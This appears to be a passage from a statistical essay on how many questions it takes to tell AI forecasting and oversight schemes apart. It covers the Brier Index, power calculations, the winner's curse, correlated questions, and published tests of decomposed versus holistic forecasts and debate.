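The Brier Index, which ForecastBench adopted in 2026, is a transformation of the average Brier score:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(average Brier score)).

The Brier index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so perfect foresight gets 100 and always saying 50% gets 50. Kučinskas and colleagues introduced it because squared probabilities are hard to interpret. On ForecastBench, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.086, and the best AI systems had 0.103. The corresponding indices are 70.6 and 67.9.

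When two schemes answer the same questions, the index always ranks them in the same order as the average Brier score, but it can change other conclusions. Kučinskas and colleagues fitted a straight line to past scores to estimate when AI systems would match superforecasters. Switching to the index moved their estimate from March to May 2027, even though the forecasts were the same.

They also say that the index is strictly proper because it preserves the order of Brier scores. A reader correctly objected in a comment that with one question the index is 100 × (1 − the gap between forecast and outcome), which isn't proper. Properness depends on expected scores, and the expected value of a square root is generally not the square root of the expected value. Murphy agrees that the index is technically improper, but notes that the problem fades as the number of questions grows.

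The average index and the average Brier score can rank two schemes differently when researchers average the indices of two sets of questions, as ForecastBench does with questions from markets and questions built from data series. Suppose one scheme has Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.25 on the two sets, and another has 0.12 and 0.16. The second scheme has the better average Brier score (0.140 against 0.145), but the first has the better average index (65.0 against 62.7).

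The square root is taken after averaging, so an overall index isn't the average of single-question indices, and a researcher can't calculate its standard error from paired differences in the usual way. Murphy instead redrew his set of resolved events at random 5,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap between the two methods' indices each time to see how much it varied. A researcher who only wants to know which of two schemes is better can test the paired Brier differences directly, then convert the two averages to indices for reporting.

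## How many questions does it take to detect a difference?

Suppose one scheme always gives the true probability and another is always ten percentage points off. If each event has a 50% chance of happening, a study needs about 785 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers can calculate the number of questions needed in advance from the average paired score difference and the spread of those differences.

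### The sample-size formula

Let d be the true average difference between the two schemes' scores, and let s be the standard deviation of the differences on single questions. With n independent questions, the standard error of the average is s/√n. At the usual 5% level, a result counts as significant if the observed average lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed average scatters around d in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% power, d must therefore lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 standard errors from zero:

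d = 2.80 × s/√n.

Rearranging gives the number of questions:

n = 7.85 × s²/d².

The 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. For 90% power it would be 10.5.

The first equation also gives the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would detect with 80% power. For the earlier made-up study of 100 questions with a standard deviation of 0.10, it is 0.028, nearly three times the true improvement of 0.01. Detecting an improvement of 0.01 would take 785 questions.

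Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same formula for tests of language models, with extra terms for the randomness in a model's answers, which repeated runs can reduce. In his example, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 questions. If each model answered a separate set, it would take about 1,450. Forecasting questions add another source of noise because each outcome depends partly on chance.

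For a perfect scheme against one that is always off by e, the Brier score gives d = e² and s² = 4e²p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. Substituting these into the formula gives

n = 7.85 × 4p(1 − p)/e².

| Size of the error | Average Brier difference | Questions if p = 0.5 | Questions if p = 0.1 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.04 | 196 | 71 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 785 | 283 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 3,140 | 1,130 |

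These figures are calculated, not measured in an experiment. They assume that the questions are independent, that every event has the same true probability, and that one scheme's forecasts always equal that probability while the other's always miss it by the same amount. If the questions were correlated, more would be needed. The log score gives nearly the same numbers, except when forecasts come close to 0 or 1.

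*Foresight Arena* estimates that detecting an AI forecaster's true advantage of 0.02 over the market price takes about 350 resolved predictions, and that detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. By the same scaling, an advantage of 0.005 would take about 5,600. In the table, halving the average Brier difference only doubles the number of questions, because the two schemes' forecasts move closer together as the difference shrinks, which reduces the noise. *Foresight Arena*'s scaling assumes constant noise, which suits a forecaster who still disagrees with the market as much but gains less from it. Comparing two oversight schemes that often disagree but are about equally accurate overall would take a similarly large number of questions.

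### When both schemes are imperfect

No real scheme is perfect, so a more realistic comparison is between a scheme that is always 15 percentage points off the true probability and one that is always 10 points off. If the true probability is 50% on every question, the expected difference in Brier score is 0.15² − 0.10² = 0.0125. The number of questions needed to detect this difference depends heavily on whether the two schemes make the same mistakes.

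If both forecasts are too high, at 65% and 60%, the gap between them is five points. If one is too high and the other too low, at 65% and 40%, the gap is 25 points. The better scheme's expected advantage is 0.0125 in both cases, because it depends only on the size of each error. But the standard deviation of the paired difference grows with the gap. At a true probability of 50%, it equals the gap, so it is 0.05 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

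| How often the errors are in the same direction | Correlation of the errors | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0 | about 1,630 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.8 | about 430 |
| Always | 1 | about 126 |

These figures are also calculated on the assumption that questions are independent. Shared errors make a difference between schemes easier to detect because they affect both scores in the same way and largely cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The two schemes that Bosse and colleagues compared probably share many errors, while schemes that use different models or sources probably share fewer.

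Researchers can't measure the correlation of the errors directly, because the true probabilities are unknown, but they can measure the gaps between the two schemes' forecasts before any question resolves. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows that these gaps limit the noise. Since 4p(1 − p) is at most 1 for any true probability p, the standard error of the average Brier difference is at most the root-mean-square gap divided by √n. For 100 questions and a root-mean-square gap of ten percentage points, the limit is 0.01, so a lead of more than 0.02 would be hard to attribute to chance.

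MacKay applies a similar rule of thumb to a 2010 tournament in which members of York's mathematics department forecast the 64 matches of the football World Cup. He won by 0.002 over a runner-up who had copied bookmakers' odds, and concluded that he had probably been lucky. His limit covers only luck in the outcomes of a particular set of questions. One scheme's advantage may also vary from question to question, which adds uncertainty about how the scheme would do on new ones.

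### Simulated contests

Computer simulations can check this arithmetic because the programmer sets the true probabilities. Bosse, then at the forecasting platform Metaculus, published one in the Metaculus Journal in 2023. He drew 1,000 true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, then drew an outcome for each. One simulated forecaster always gave the true probability. The others added random noise to its log odds, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. He scored them all with the log score, used paired tests to compare each noisy forecaster with the perfect one on various numbers of questions, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

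The perfect forecaster's average log score was 0.501 and the noisiest forecaster's was 0.581. Bosse found that with 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill would be significant less than half the time. With 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time. A forecaster with half as much noise, whose forecasts were off by 6.5 points on average, beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the sample-size formula gives about 230 questions to distinguish the noisiest forecaster from the perfect one, and about 800 for the one with half the noise.

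Aldous simulated pairs of imperfect forecasters answering 100 questions, ten at each true probability of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Each forecaster's estimates were off by a fixed number of percentage points, up or down at random. The table gives the chance that the more accurate forecaster got the better score.

| More accurate forecaster's error | Against 5 points | Against 10 points | Against 15 points | Against 20 points |
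|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 73% | 87% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 points | | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| 10 points | | | 78% | 92% |
| 15 points | | | | 76% |

If one forecaster's errors are 10 points and another's are 15, the more accurate forecaster gets the better score 78% of the time. Showing that the lead is not due to chance is much harder. If every true probability were 50% and the errors independent, the lead would reach significance in only about 10% of such studies.

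### Choosing the best of many schemes

A researcher developing a decomposition scheme might try different instructions, numbers of subquestions and models, then keep the version with the best score. That version may not be the most accurate. Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants, whose errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 points and who answered the same 100 questions as the pairs. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, whose error was about ten points, and the most accurate contestants never won.

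As in the archery contest, but on a larger scale, there are so many less accurate contestants that a few err towards the actual outcomes often enough to beat the best. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which an event has a true probability of 50%, and Alice says 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Alice is the best forecaster but can't win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't.

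The paradox depends on the best contestants being nearly perfect. When Aldous used errors ranging from 15 to 45 points, the chance of winning fell with rank, although the very best contestants still won less often than he thought people would guess. He also warns that his model treats contestants' errors as independent, whereas people who use the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction. Variants of one oversight scheme would probably share even more of their errors, which should weaken the paradox.

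The Good Judgment Project identified its superforecasters by their rank at the end of seasons of more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*). Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend starting with thousands of forecasters and picking the top 2%. Aldous quotes the project's researchers as reporting that the superforecasters stayed accurate over hundreds of questions, two years in a row. That is good evidence that the selection found real skill, though the project also put them into elite teams, which may have helped. Picking a group is also safer than picking a single winner, because a few lucky members do little harm.

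Frongillo and colleagues prove a general limit on how many questions a researcher needs to pick a good forecaster from k candidates. Suppose the researcher picks the one with the best total Brier score, and wants the winner's mean squared error to be within ε of the best candidate's, except with probability δ. It is enough to have

2 × ln(k/δ)/ε²

independent questions. For two candidates, a margin of 0.01 and a 20% chance of failure, this comes to about 46,000 questions. For 300 candidates it is about 146,000, so having 150 times as many candidates takes only about three times as many questions. These numbers are far larger than the 785 in the earlier table because the guarantee covers any set of forecasters, including ones who disagree wildly, and the proof does not use pairing. Frongillo and colleagues also show that, in the hardest cases, no method can do better than a number proportional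 to ln(k)/ε².

The guarantee requires independent questions. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues prove in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) that no method can reliably find the best forecaster if all the events are copies of one another, however many there are. They also explain why picking a single winner encourages exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and knows that her only rival will say 90%. If she says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen. If she says 95%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks is four times as likely. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results said he had modelled his competitors' entries and searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize. Developers who tune an oversight scheme to top a leaderboard have the same incentive to exaggerate.

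Trying many variants also raises the chance of a false positive. If 20 variants were all exactly as good as the existing scheme, and the comparisons were independent, at least one would look significantly better about 40% of the time. A standard correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 variants, keeping the same power then requires about 1.9 times as many questions. A simpler safeguard is to pick the best variant on one set of questions and test only that variant on a new set.

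### Significant results from small studies

In the made-up study of 100 questions, decomposition improves the Brier score by 0.01 and the standard error is also 0.01. An observed improvement is significant only if it is at least 0.0196, almost twice the true improvement. Across many such studies, the average difference among the significant results would be about 0.025, 2.5 times the true one, and about 1% of the significant results would favour the wrong scheme.

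Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that the relative overstatement grows as power falls. Significant results overstate the difference by about 13% on average at 80% power, and by about 40% at 50% power. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that a significant result from a clinical trial with 13% power, the median in its analysis, overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9. In *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), Gelman and Carlin propose that researchers calculate these errors when designing a study. In their extreme example, with 6% power, significant results overstated the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% had the wrong sign.

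Assuming that a difference must be strong because it showed up in a small study is a mistake that *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* calls the "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger" fallacy. The mistake can also make the next study too small. Someone who planned a follow-up around an improvement of 0.025 would calculate that 126 questions were enough. If the true improvement were 0.01, the follow-up would have a power of about 20%, and its likely failure to detect the improvement would look like evidence against decomposition. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes the same sequence in medicine, where an inflated first result leads to a confirmatory trial with far too few patients.

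The philosopher Deborah Mayo disputes this way of putting the problem in *Do "underpowered" tests "exaggerate" population effects?* (2022). She agrees that an estimate exaggerates when good evidence shows that the true value is smaller, but argues that this conclusion comes from knowing the true value, not from the power of the test. She is right that low power alone can't show how far a particular result is from the truth, since the true difference is unknown. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, quotes Gelman as saying that these calculations have mainly "rhetorical value" for designing studies and interpreting results. Lakens contrasts this with the 2014 paper, which recommended them both before and after collecting data. The calculations are most useful before a study, when a researcher can ask what a significant result would look like if the improvement were only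 as large as earlier evidence suggests.

### What a null result shows

The made-up study of 100 questions would usually miss the improvement, so a non-significant result would be only weak evidence that the two schemes are equally good. The confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of differences compatible with the data.

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether AI models forecast better after deliberating, using 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament. When different models all had the same information, deliberation improved their log score by 0.020, a statistically significant result (p = 0.017). When the information was divided among the models, the improvement was slightly larger, 0.022, but it was not significant (p = 0.18) because the differences varied more from question to question.

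Deliberation may help even when the models don't share information. Based on the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is about 0.004 to 0.036 when they share information and about −0.011 to 0.055 when they don't. The second interval contains the whole of the first. With as much variation as in the second case, detecting an improvement of 0.022 would take about 910 questions. The null result does make a large improvement, such as 0.10, very unlikely.

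Showing that two schemes are equally good takes more questions than showing that one is better. A researcher first has to decide how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data for the whole confidence interval to lie within that limit. If the limit is 0.01 in either direction, the standard deviation is 0.10 and the schemes really are equal, about 1,050 questions give an 80% chance of showing it.

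### Do undetectable differences matter?

A reader of Bosse's simulation asked whether anyone should care which forecaster is better if 100 questions aren't enough to tell them apart. Bosse replied that being consistently off by about ten points matters, and that even an error of that size is hard to detect with standard tests.

The reader's argument is strongest when someone has to choose between two schemes that cost the same. She should pick the one with the better score, even if the lead isn't statistically significant. She will usually be right, and if she isn't, the loss on each forecast will probably be small. But small losses add up over many decisions, and a study's ability to detect a difference depends on its size, not on how much the difference matters.

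Suppose a manager repeatedly decides whether to pay for a precaution that would prevent a $10,000 loss. She pays if the forecast probability of the loss times $10,000 exceeds the precaution's price, and prices are spread evenly between zero and $10,000. A forecast that is ten percentage points off then costs her an average of $50 per decision (½ × 0.1² × $10,000). If decomposition removed the error for an extra $10 per forecast, she would save a net $40,000 over 1,000 decisions, yet a study of 100 questions would probably miss the difference.

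*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends designing a test around the smallest difference that would change the decision. If decomposition cost the manager an extra $100 per forecast, it would pay for itself only by removing an error of more than about 14 points, or 0.02 on the Brier score. She would need about 390 questions on evenly balanced events to detect a difference of that size, assuming the decomposed forecasts were perfect.

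## What have tests of decomposed against holistic forecasts found?

Bosse and colleagues compared the two kinds of forecast on 500 questions and found an average Brier score of 0.141 for the holistic forecasts and 0.132 for the decomposed ones. This is probably the clearest published evidence that decomposition helps, but it is weak because the study had only about a third of the questions it needed and the decomposed forecasts had advantages unrelated to splitting up the question. Most other tests are smaller or report no measure of uncertainty, and their results conflict.

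### The 500-question test

To see how much of the gain could be luck, Bosse and colleagues drew 500 questions at random from their 500, allowing repeats, and compared the two average scores again. They did this 10,000 times, and the decomposed forecasts scored better in 94.4% of the draws. Their abstract calls the improvement significant, but this narrowly misses the 95% needed to pass a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, which checks only whether decomposition is better. Researchers normally use a two-sided test, because decomposition could also do harm, and that requires 97.5%. The two-sided p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the schemes were equally good) is about 0.11.

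The 94.4% is enough to work out how noisy the comparison was. If the differences in the draws follow a bell curve, 94.4% of them favour decomposition when their average lies 1.59 standard errors from zero. The gain was 0.009, so the standard error is 0.009/1.59, or about 0.0057. Multiplying by √500 gives a standard deviation of about 0.13 for the paired difference on a single question. By the sample-size formula, 80% power would take

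500 × (2.80/1.59)² ≈ 1,550 questions.

That assumes the true improvement is 0.009. If it is half as large, the number of questions needed rises to about 6,200. With 500 questions, the study had about 36% power to detect an improvement of 0.009, and its minimum detectable difference was 0.016. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.002 to a gain of 0.020. Bosse and colleagues had 1,499 questions available, and testing decomposition on all of them would have raised the power to about 78%.

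They also give a separate interval for each scheme's score, 0.122 to 0.161 for the holistic forecasts and 0.115 to 0.149 for the decomposed ones. The intervals overlap heavily, but they don't account for both schemes having answered the same questions. If the schemes had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would have been about 0.013, and the study would have needed more than five times as many questions per scheme.

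### Other explanations for the gain

Even a clear gain would not show that decomposition caused it. Gemini 3 Pro wrote both sets of forecasts, but for the decomposed ones it also read GPT-5's research on every subquestion. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a proof by Ao and colleagues that if two AI systems differ both in how they divide up the work and in what information they see, no difference in their results can be credited to the division of work alone.

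The extra research was also more recent, as GPT-5 researched the main questions on about 21 October 2025 and the subquestions two days later. If decisive news arrived at a steady rate over the 71 days to the end of the year, two days would settle about 14 of the 500 questions. Scoring a perfect 0 on those 14, instead of the usual 0.141, would improve the overall average by 0.004, nearly half of the gain. The real effect was probably smaller, since many events can only be settled at the deadline and the searches would have missed some news.

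Extra computing effort can improve forecasts without any subquestions, because an AI model gives different answers when it tackles the same question several times. Murphy ran his forecasting agent five times on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, and the five forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If single runs scatter around the model's average answer with a standard deviation of σ, averaging K independent runs lowers the expected Brier score by

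σ²(1 − 1/K).

If forecasts scatter by 10 points from run to run, averaging five runs lowers the expected Brier score by 0.008, which is almost the whole gain from decomposition. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a gain from combining runs. A fine-tuned model that worked from ten independent runs of the same question had a Brier score of 0.138, against 0.152 for the raw forecasts, though some of that improvement may come from the fine-tuning.

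A fairer holistic forecast would therefore use as much effort as the decomposed one, on the same days. For example, GPT-5 could research the whole question four more times, and Gemini 3 Pro could read all five reports.

### Prompts that ask for decomposition

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 prompts against a plain request for a probability. They used four language models (including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024. All the prompts supplied the same questions and no research, so differences in information cannot explain the results. The three prompts closest to decomposition were Event Decomposition, Time Decomposition and Fermi Estimate, which builds a rough number from guesses about its parts. In the table, a negative difference means the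 prompt improved the Brier score.

| Prompt | Difference, main analysis | Difference, simple average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event Decomposition | +0.007 | +0.002 | 0.128 |
| Time Decomposition | −0.008 | −0.013 | 0.149 |
| Fermi Estimate | +0.008 | +0.004 | 0.153 |

The main analysis allowed for differences between questions and between models. None of the three prompts differed significantly from the plain request in either analysis.

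The study was too small to reliably detect an improvement of 0.009. Four models and 100 questions give nearly 400 comparisons per prompt, but only 100 outcomes. For Event Decomposition, the minimum detectable difference is 0.018 if the four models' score differences are uncorrelated, and 0.036 if they are perfectly correlated. An improvement of 0.009 lies inside the 95% confidence interval for each of the three prompts, so these results are compatible with the gain Bosse and colleagues found.

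In a second experiment with six models, one prompt did significant harm, worsening the Brier score by 0.023. Experienced human forecasters had written it for ForecastBench. It told the model to state its odds, think of two or three related statements, give new odds on the assumption that each was true, and then settle on a final answer. To combine such judgments properly, a forecaster needs more than that. If X is the event and S is a related statement, then

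P(X) = P(S) × P(X if S is true) + (1 − P(S)) × P(X if S is false).

The prompt asked only for P(X if S is true). A model that thinks of statements favourable to the event, and never considers how unlikely they are, will forecast too high. This may have happened here, since the average forecast was 50% under this prompt and 38% under one of the others. Splitting a question into parts can make forecasts worse if the procedure omits some of the probabilities needed to combine the parts.

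### Multiplying the steps

The Sentencing Bill forecast multiplied the chances of three steps that all had to happen. In an early test of this method, the pseudonymous blogger niplav (2024) gave GPT-4 a set of 100 Metaculus questions that had resolved after its training. Multiplying the chances of the steps gave an average log score of 0.206, against 0.439 for a direct forecast. The blogger had put a 75% chance on the opposite result.

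These scores have no standard errors, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A gap of 0.233 over 100 questions would be significant unless the paired differences had a standard deviation of more than about 1.2. A bigger problem is the design, because the direct prompt told GPT-4 to give only a number, while the other had it write out its reasoning. niplav suspected that the extra thinking was what helped. The better score, 0.206, is also surprisingly good for a model without access to news. Assuming natural logarithms, a forecaster who always knew the true probability would average 0.206 only if the events were typically about 5% or 95% likely. The questions may have been very lopsided, or the scoring may contain a mistake.

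Several writers whom niplav lists had argued that multiplying a chain of probabilities reliably gives too low a forecast. The Sentencing Bill example shows one way this can happen. The correct product was 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.30, where each number assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. A subforecaster who doesn't know this would put the chance that the House of Lords passes the bill by the deadline at 0.60, because the bill might not get that far. Another would put the chance of an agreed text at 0.30. Multiplying these gives 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.14, less than half the correct figure, even though each subforecaster correctly answered the question they had in mind. Isolating subforecasters makes this mistake easier to make.

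Forecasts that are too low can still win a test. About 29% of the events in Bosse and colleagues' full set happened, and they put the figure for Metaculus at roughly 30%. Their AI models' forecasts averaged between 37% and 42%. On questions like these, any procedure that lowers probabilities will tend to improve the score, whether or not it improves reasoning about the parts. A researcher could check for this by rewording half the questions so that yes is the usual answer.

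### Agents that build a forecast from parts

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to keep information constant while changing only how AI agents worked together. They ran five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 resolved Polymarket questions, with the same tools and without web search. In one, a planner split the question into subquestions, handed them to specialists and combined their answers. The others were an average of independent forecasts, a debate, a fixed sequence of stages, and a group that revised its forecasts until they agreed. They deliberately let the amount of computing vary, and the planner used about 3.2 times as much as the average of independent forecasts.

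No difference between any two arrangements was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They had expected differences of 0.02 to 0.05, and they adopted the *Foresight Arena* estimate that detecting a difference of 0.02 takes 350 questions. By that estimate, 100 questions can detect a difference of about 0.037, or about 0.049 after a correction for all ten pairs, so they could detect only the very largest difference they expected. Every agent could also look up the market's price history, which probably made the five sets of forecasts more similar.

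The agent in Cao, Du and colleagues' *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) first calculates a base probability, using a statistical model where possible. It then lists factors that the model leaves out and gives each a multiplier for the odds. Suppose the base probability is 20%, which is odds of 0.25. If one factor doubles the odds and another raises them by half, the odds become 0.25 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.75, a probability of 43%. Multiplying the factors is valid only if they are independent given the outcome, so the agent has to merge or drop factors that share a cause.

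Cao and colleagues compared this agent with an ordinary search agent on live questions that resolved in April and May 2026. On 831 questions with GPT-5.4, the structured forecasts had better Brier scores by 0.012 on Polymarket, 0.016 on Kalshi (another prediction market) and 0.035 on FutureX, a benchmark. They also did better on all three sources with two other models. These gains are larger than the one Bosse and colleagues found, but the main results have no confidence intervals. If the paired differences were as noisy as in Bosse and colleagues' test, 831 independent questions would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.012. Each source had fewer questions, and many were about stock prices, which tend to move together.

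The FutureX gain depends heavily on a few questions. On the benchmark's first level, the ordinary GPT-5.4 agent scored 0.288, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.097 with the same method. The published averages imply that this level held about a tenth of the FutureX questions but produced more than half of the gain. A few confident but wrong forecasts by the ordinary agent would be enough to explain its large share.

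On the 90 Polymarket questions where Cao and colleagues counted searches, the structured agent made fewer searches than the ordinary one at medium and high reasoning effort, so extra searching can't explain its gains there. But it looked for different things, such as the option prices its statistical model needed, so better data may have mattered more than splitting the question into factors. They tested the splitting more directly by giving the agent the same kind of factors and letting it weigh them in prose instead of multiplying them. The Brier score was 0.0815 with prose and 0.0764 with multiplication, on only 37 questions. For a gap that small to be significant, the paired differences would need a standard deviation below 0.016, an eighth of that in Bosse and colleagues' test.

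### Human forecasters

Research on people gives decomposition mixed support, mostly from tasks unlike yes/no forecasting. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) studied estimates of quantities that can be calculated by multiplying parts. Someone who has no idea of a country's yearly petrol use may still make a fair guess at the number of cars and the amount each one uses. When they reanalysed two earlier studies, they found that decomposition had improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not on six others. In new experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems, and decomposition again helped when the answers were extreme and uncertain.

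Those conditions rarely hold for forecasting questions with middling odds. A probability can't be wrong by a factor of a thousand unless it is tiny, so the closest parallel is a very unlikely event, such as an accident that requires several failures at once.

In a 2006 review of research on human forecasting, which niplav quotes, Lawrence and colleagues found surprisingly little work on decomposition from the previous 25 years. Only a few studies compared it with a control group that forecast holistically. In one of these, people extrapolated a data series more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. In another, people made better forecasts when they judged the effects of special events one at a time instead of all at once.

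The review also cites a warning from Goodwin and Wright (1993) that decomposition can reduce accuracy. This may happen when the smaller judgments are more complex or less familiar than the original one, or when there are so many that people get tired. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* noted that decomposition helps oversight only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Forecasting studies could check this more directly than most other studies because many subquestions also resolve, so a researcher can score the subforecasts and compare their accuracy with that of forecasts of the main question.

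Subquestions chosen in advance may also miss what changes the forecast. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked language models to name in advance the factual questions on which their own forecasts would disagree. They then had the models forecast 15 Metaculus events and 59 college basketball games many times, and extracted the actual disagreements. The predicted questions matched the actual ones less often than a random shuffle would have. For one game, a model expected its forecasts to disagree about whether free throws would be decisive, but they differed over how often one team had forced turnovers in an earlier game. This suggests that a scheme which fixes its subquestions at the start may focus on points that hardly change the forecast. The predicted subquestions were not necessarily useless, though, because a question on which every run agrees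 can still be important.

### Deliberation as a comparison

Testing another scheme can take far fewer questions. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, three AI models forecast each of 202 questions separately, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then forecast again. The study compared the median forecast before and after this exchange in four versions of the setup. Negative changes in the log score are improvements.

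| Version | Change in log score | Standard deviation | p-value | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | −0.020 | 0.117 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Different models, divided information | −0.022 | 0.237 | 0.18 | 0.047 |
| Copies of one model, same information | +0.020 | 0.194 | 0.14 | 0.038 |
| Copies of one model, divided information | +0.008 | 0.308 | 0.72 | 0.061 |

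The first two gains are almost the same size, but only the less noisy one, 0.020, is significant. It can be significant despite being smaller than its minimum detectable difference of 0.023, because a result becomes significant at 1.96 standard errors, here about 0.016. The minimum detectable difference is larger because a true effect of 0.016 would reach significance only about half the time. The gain's p-value of 0.017 would not be significant after a correction for four tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125.

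In the deliberation study, different models with the same information gained 0.009 on the Brier score, the same as the gain from decomposition in Bosse and colleagues' test. The standard deviation of the paired difference was only 0.051, compared with about 0.13 in the decomposition test, so detecting the gain with 80% power would take about 260 questions instead of 1,550. The standard deviation was probably smaller because the models in the deliberation study revised their own earlier forecasts, which kept the two forecasts for each question close together. In the decomposition test, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a new forecast from a much longer set of research, and forecasts that move further apart make the comparison noisier.

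### Judges who know less than their advisers

None of these studies used a judge who was clearly weaker than the system giving advice, the situation oversight schemes are meant for. Researchers have tested that situation on other kinds of question. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges on reading comprehension, mathematics, coding, logic and problems involving images. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer assigned to it at random. They also did better with debate than without any help on the reading tasks, where the debaters could see a text that the judges couldn't, but results on the other tasks were mixed.

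*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, judged by people in some experiments and by weaker AI models in others. Debate made the human judges more accurate, especially those who had been less confident. The effects on the AI judges ranged from significant improvements to declines. No published test of debate or decomposition appears to have had people or weaker AI models judge forecasting questions.

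The time required is one possible reason. To compare decomposed with direct forecasts by people, niplav suggested having four forecasters make 70 forecasts between them, choosing the method at random each time. At 20 minutes per forecast, each person would work for less than six hours. But the holistic Brier scores in Bosse and colleagues' test had a standard deviation of about 0.22 from question to question. If people's scores varied as much, an experiment with 35 forecasts of each kind could reliably detect only differences of about 0.15 or more, which is larger than the average score of 0.141. If the noise matched that in Bosse and colleagues' test, a paired test would need two forecasts on each of 1,550 questions to detect an improvement of 0.009. At 20 minutes each, that is more than 1,000 hours of work.

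## What happens when the questions are correlated?

The question counts so far assume that every question adds independent evidence. Many don't, because one election, war or court ruling can settle several questions at once. If 500 questions come in 50 groups of ten related ones, they may carry only as much information as 179 independent questions. A researcher who ignores this will too often report differences that don't exist.

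### Ten questions about one election

The power of a paired comparison depends on whether the paired score differences are correlated across questions, not just on whether the outcomes are. In a hypothetical example, ten questions ask whether ten different policies will become law next year. A party that supports all of them has a 50% chance of winning an election. If it wins, each policy has an 80% chance of passing, and if it loses, 20%. Each policy therefore has a 50% chance overall. The decomposed forecast is 50% for all ten, which is correct, and the holistic forecast is 60%.

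On each question, the decomposed forecast's Brier score is worse by 0.09 if the policy passes and better by 0.11 if it doesn't, so it is better by 0.01 on average. But if the party wins, about eight of the ten policies pass, and the holistic forecast scores better by about 0.05 per question. If the party loses, the decomposed forecast scores better by about 0.07. The holistic forecast gets the better total about 49% of the time, compared with 38% if the ten questions were independent. With 100 independent questions, it would get the better total only about 14% of the time, but with 100 policies that depend on this election, it would still do so half the time.

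Now suppose the holistic forecast is 60% for five of the policies and 40% for the other five. The outcomes are just as correlated as before, but the decomposed forecast has an expected lead of 0.01 per question whoever wins the election, because the party's victory helps the holistic forecast on five questions and hurts it on the other five.

For the Brier score, the covariance of the paired differences on two questions (a measure of how far they move together) is

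4(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂) × the covariance of the two outcomes,

where a and b are the two schemes' forecasts. If the schemes disagree in the same direction on both questions, the differences are as correlated as the outcomes, here 0.36. If they disagree in opposite directions, the correlation changes sign. If they agree on one of the questions, its difference is always zero and the covariance disappears. The log score works the same way, with gaps in log odds.

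Shared mistakes can also link the differences. If one scheme's research missed an important opinion poll, all ten of its forecasts would suffer.

### The effective number of questions

The effective number of questions is the number of independent questions that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. Suppose that n questions fall into clusters of m, and that the paired differences on any two questions in a cluster have a correlation of r. Each difference varies together with the m − 1 others in its cluster, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)r. The effective number is therefore

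n/(1 + (m − 1)r).

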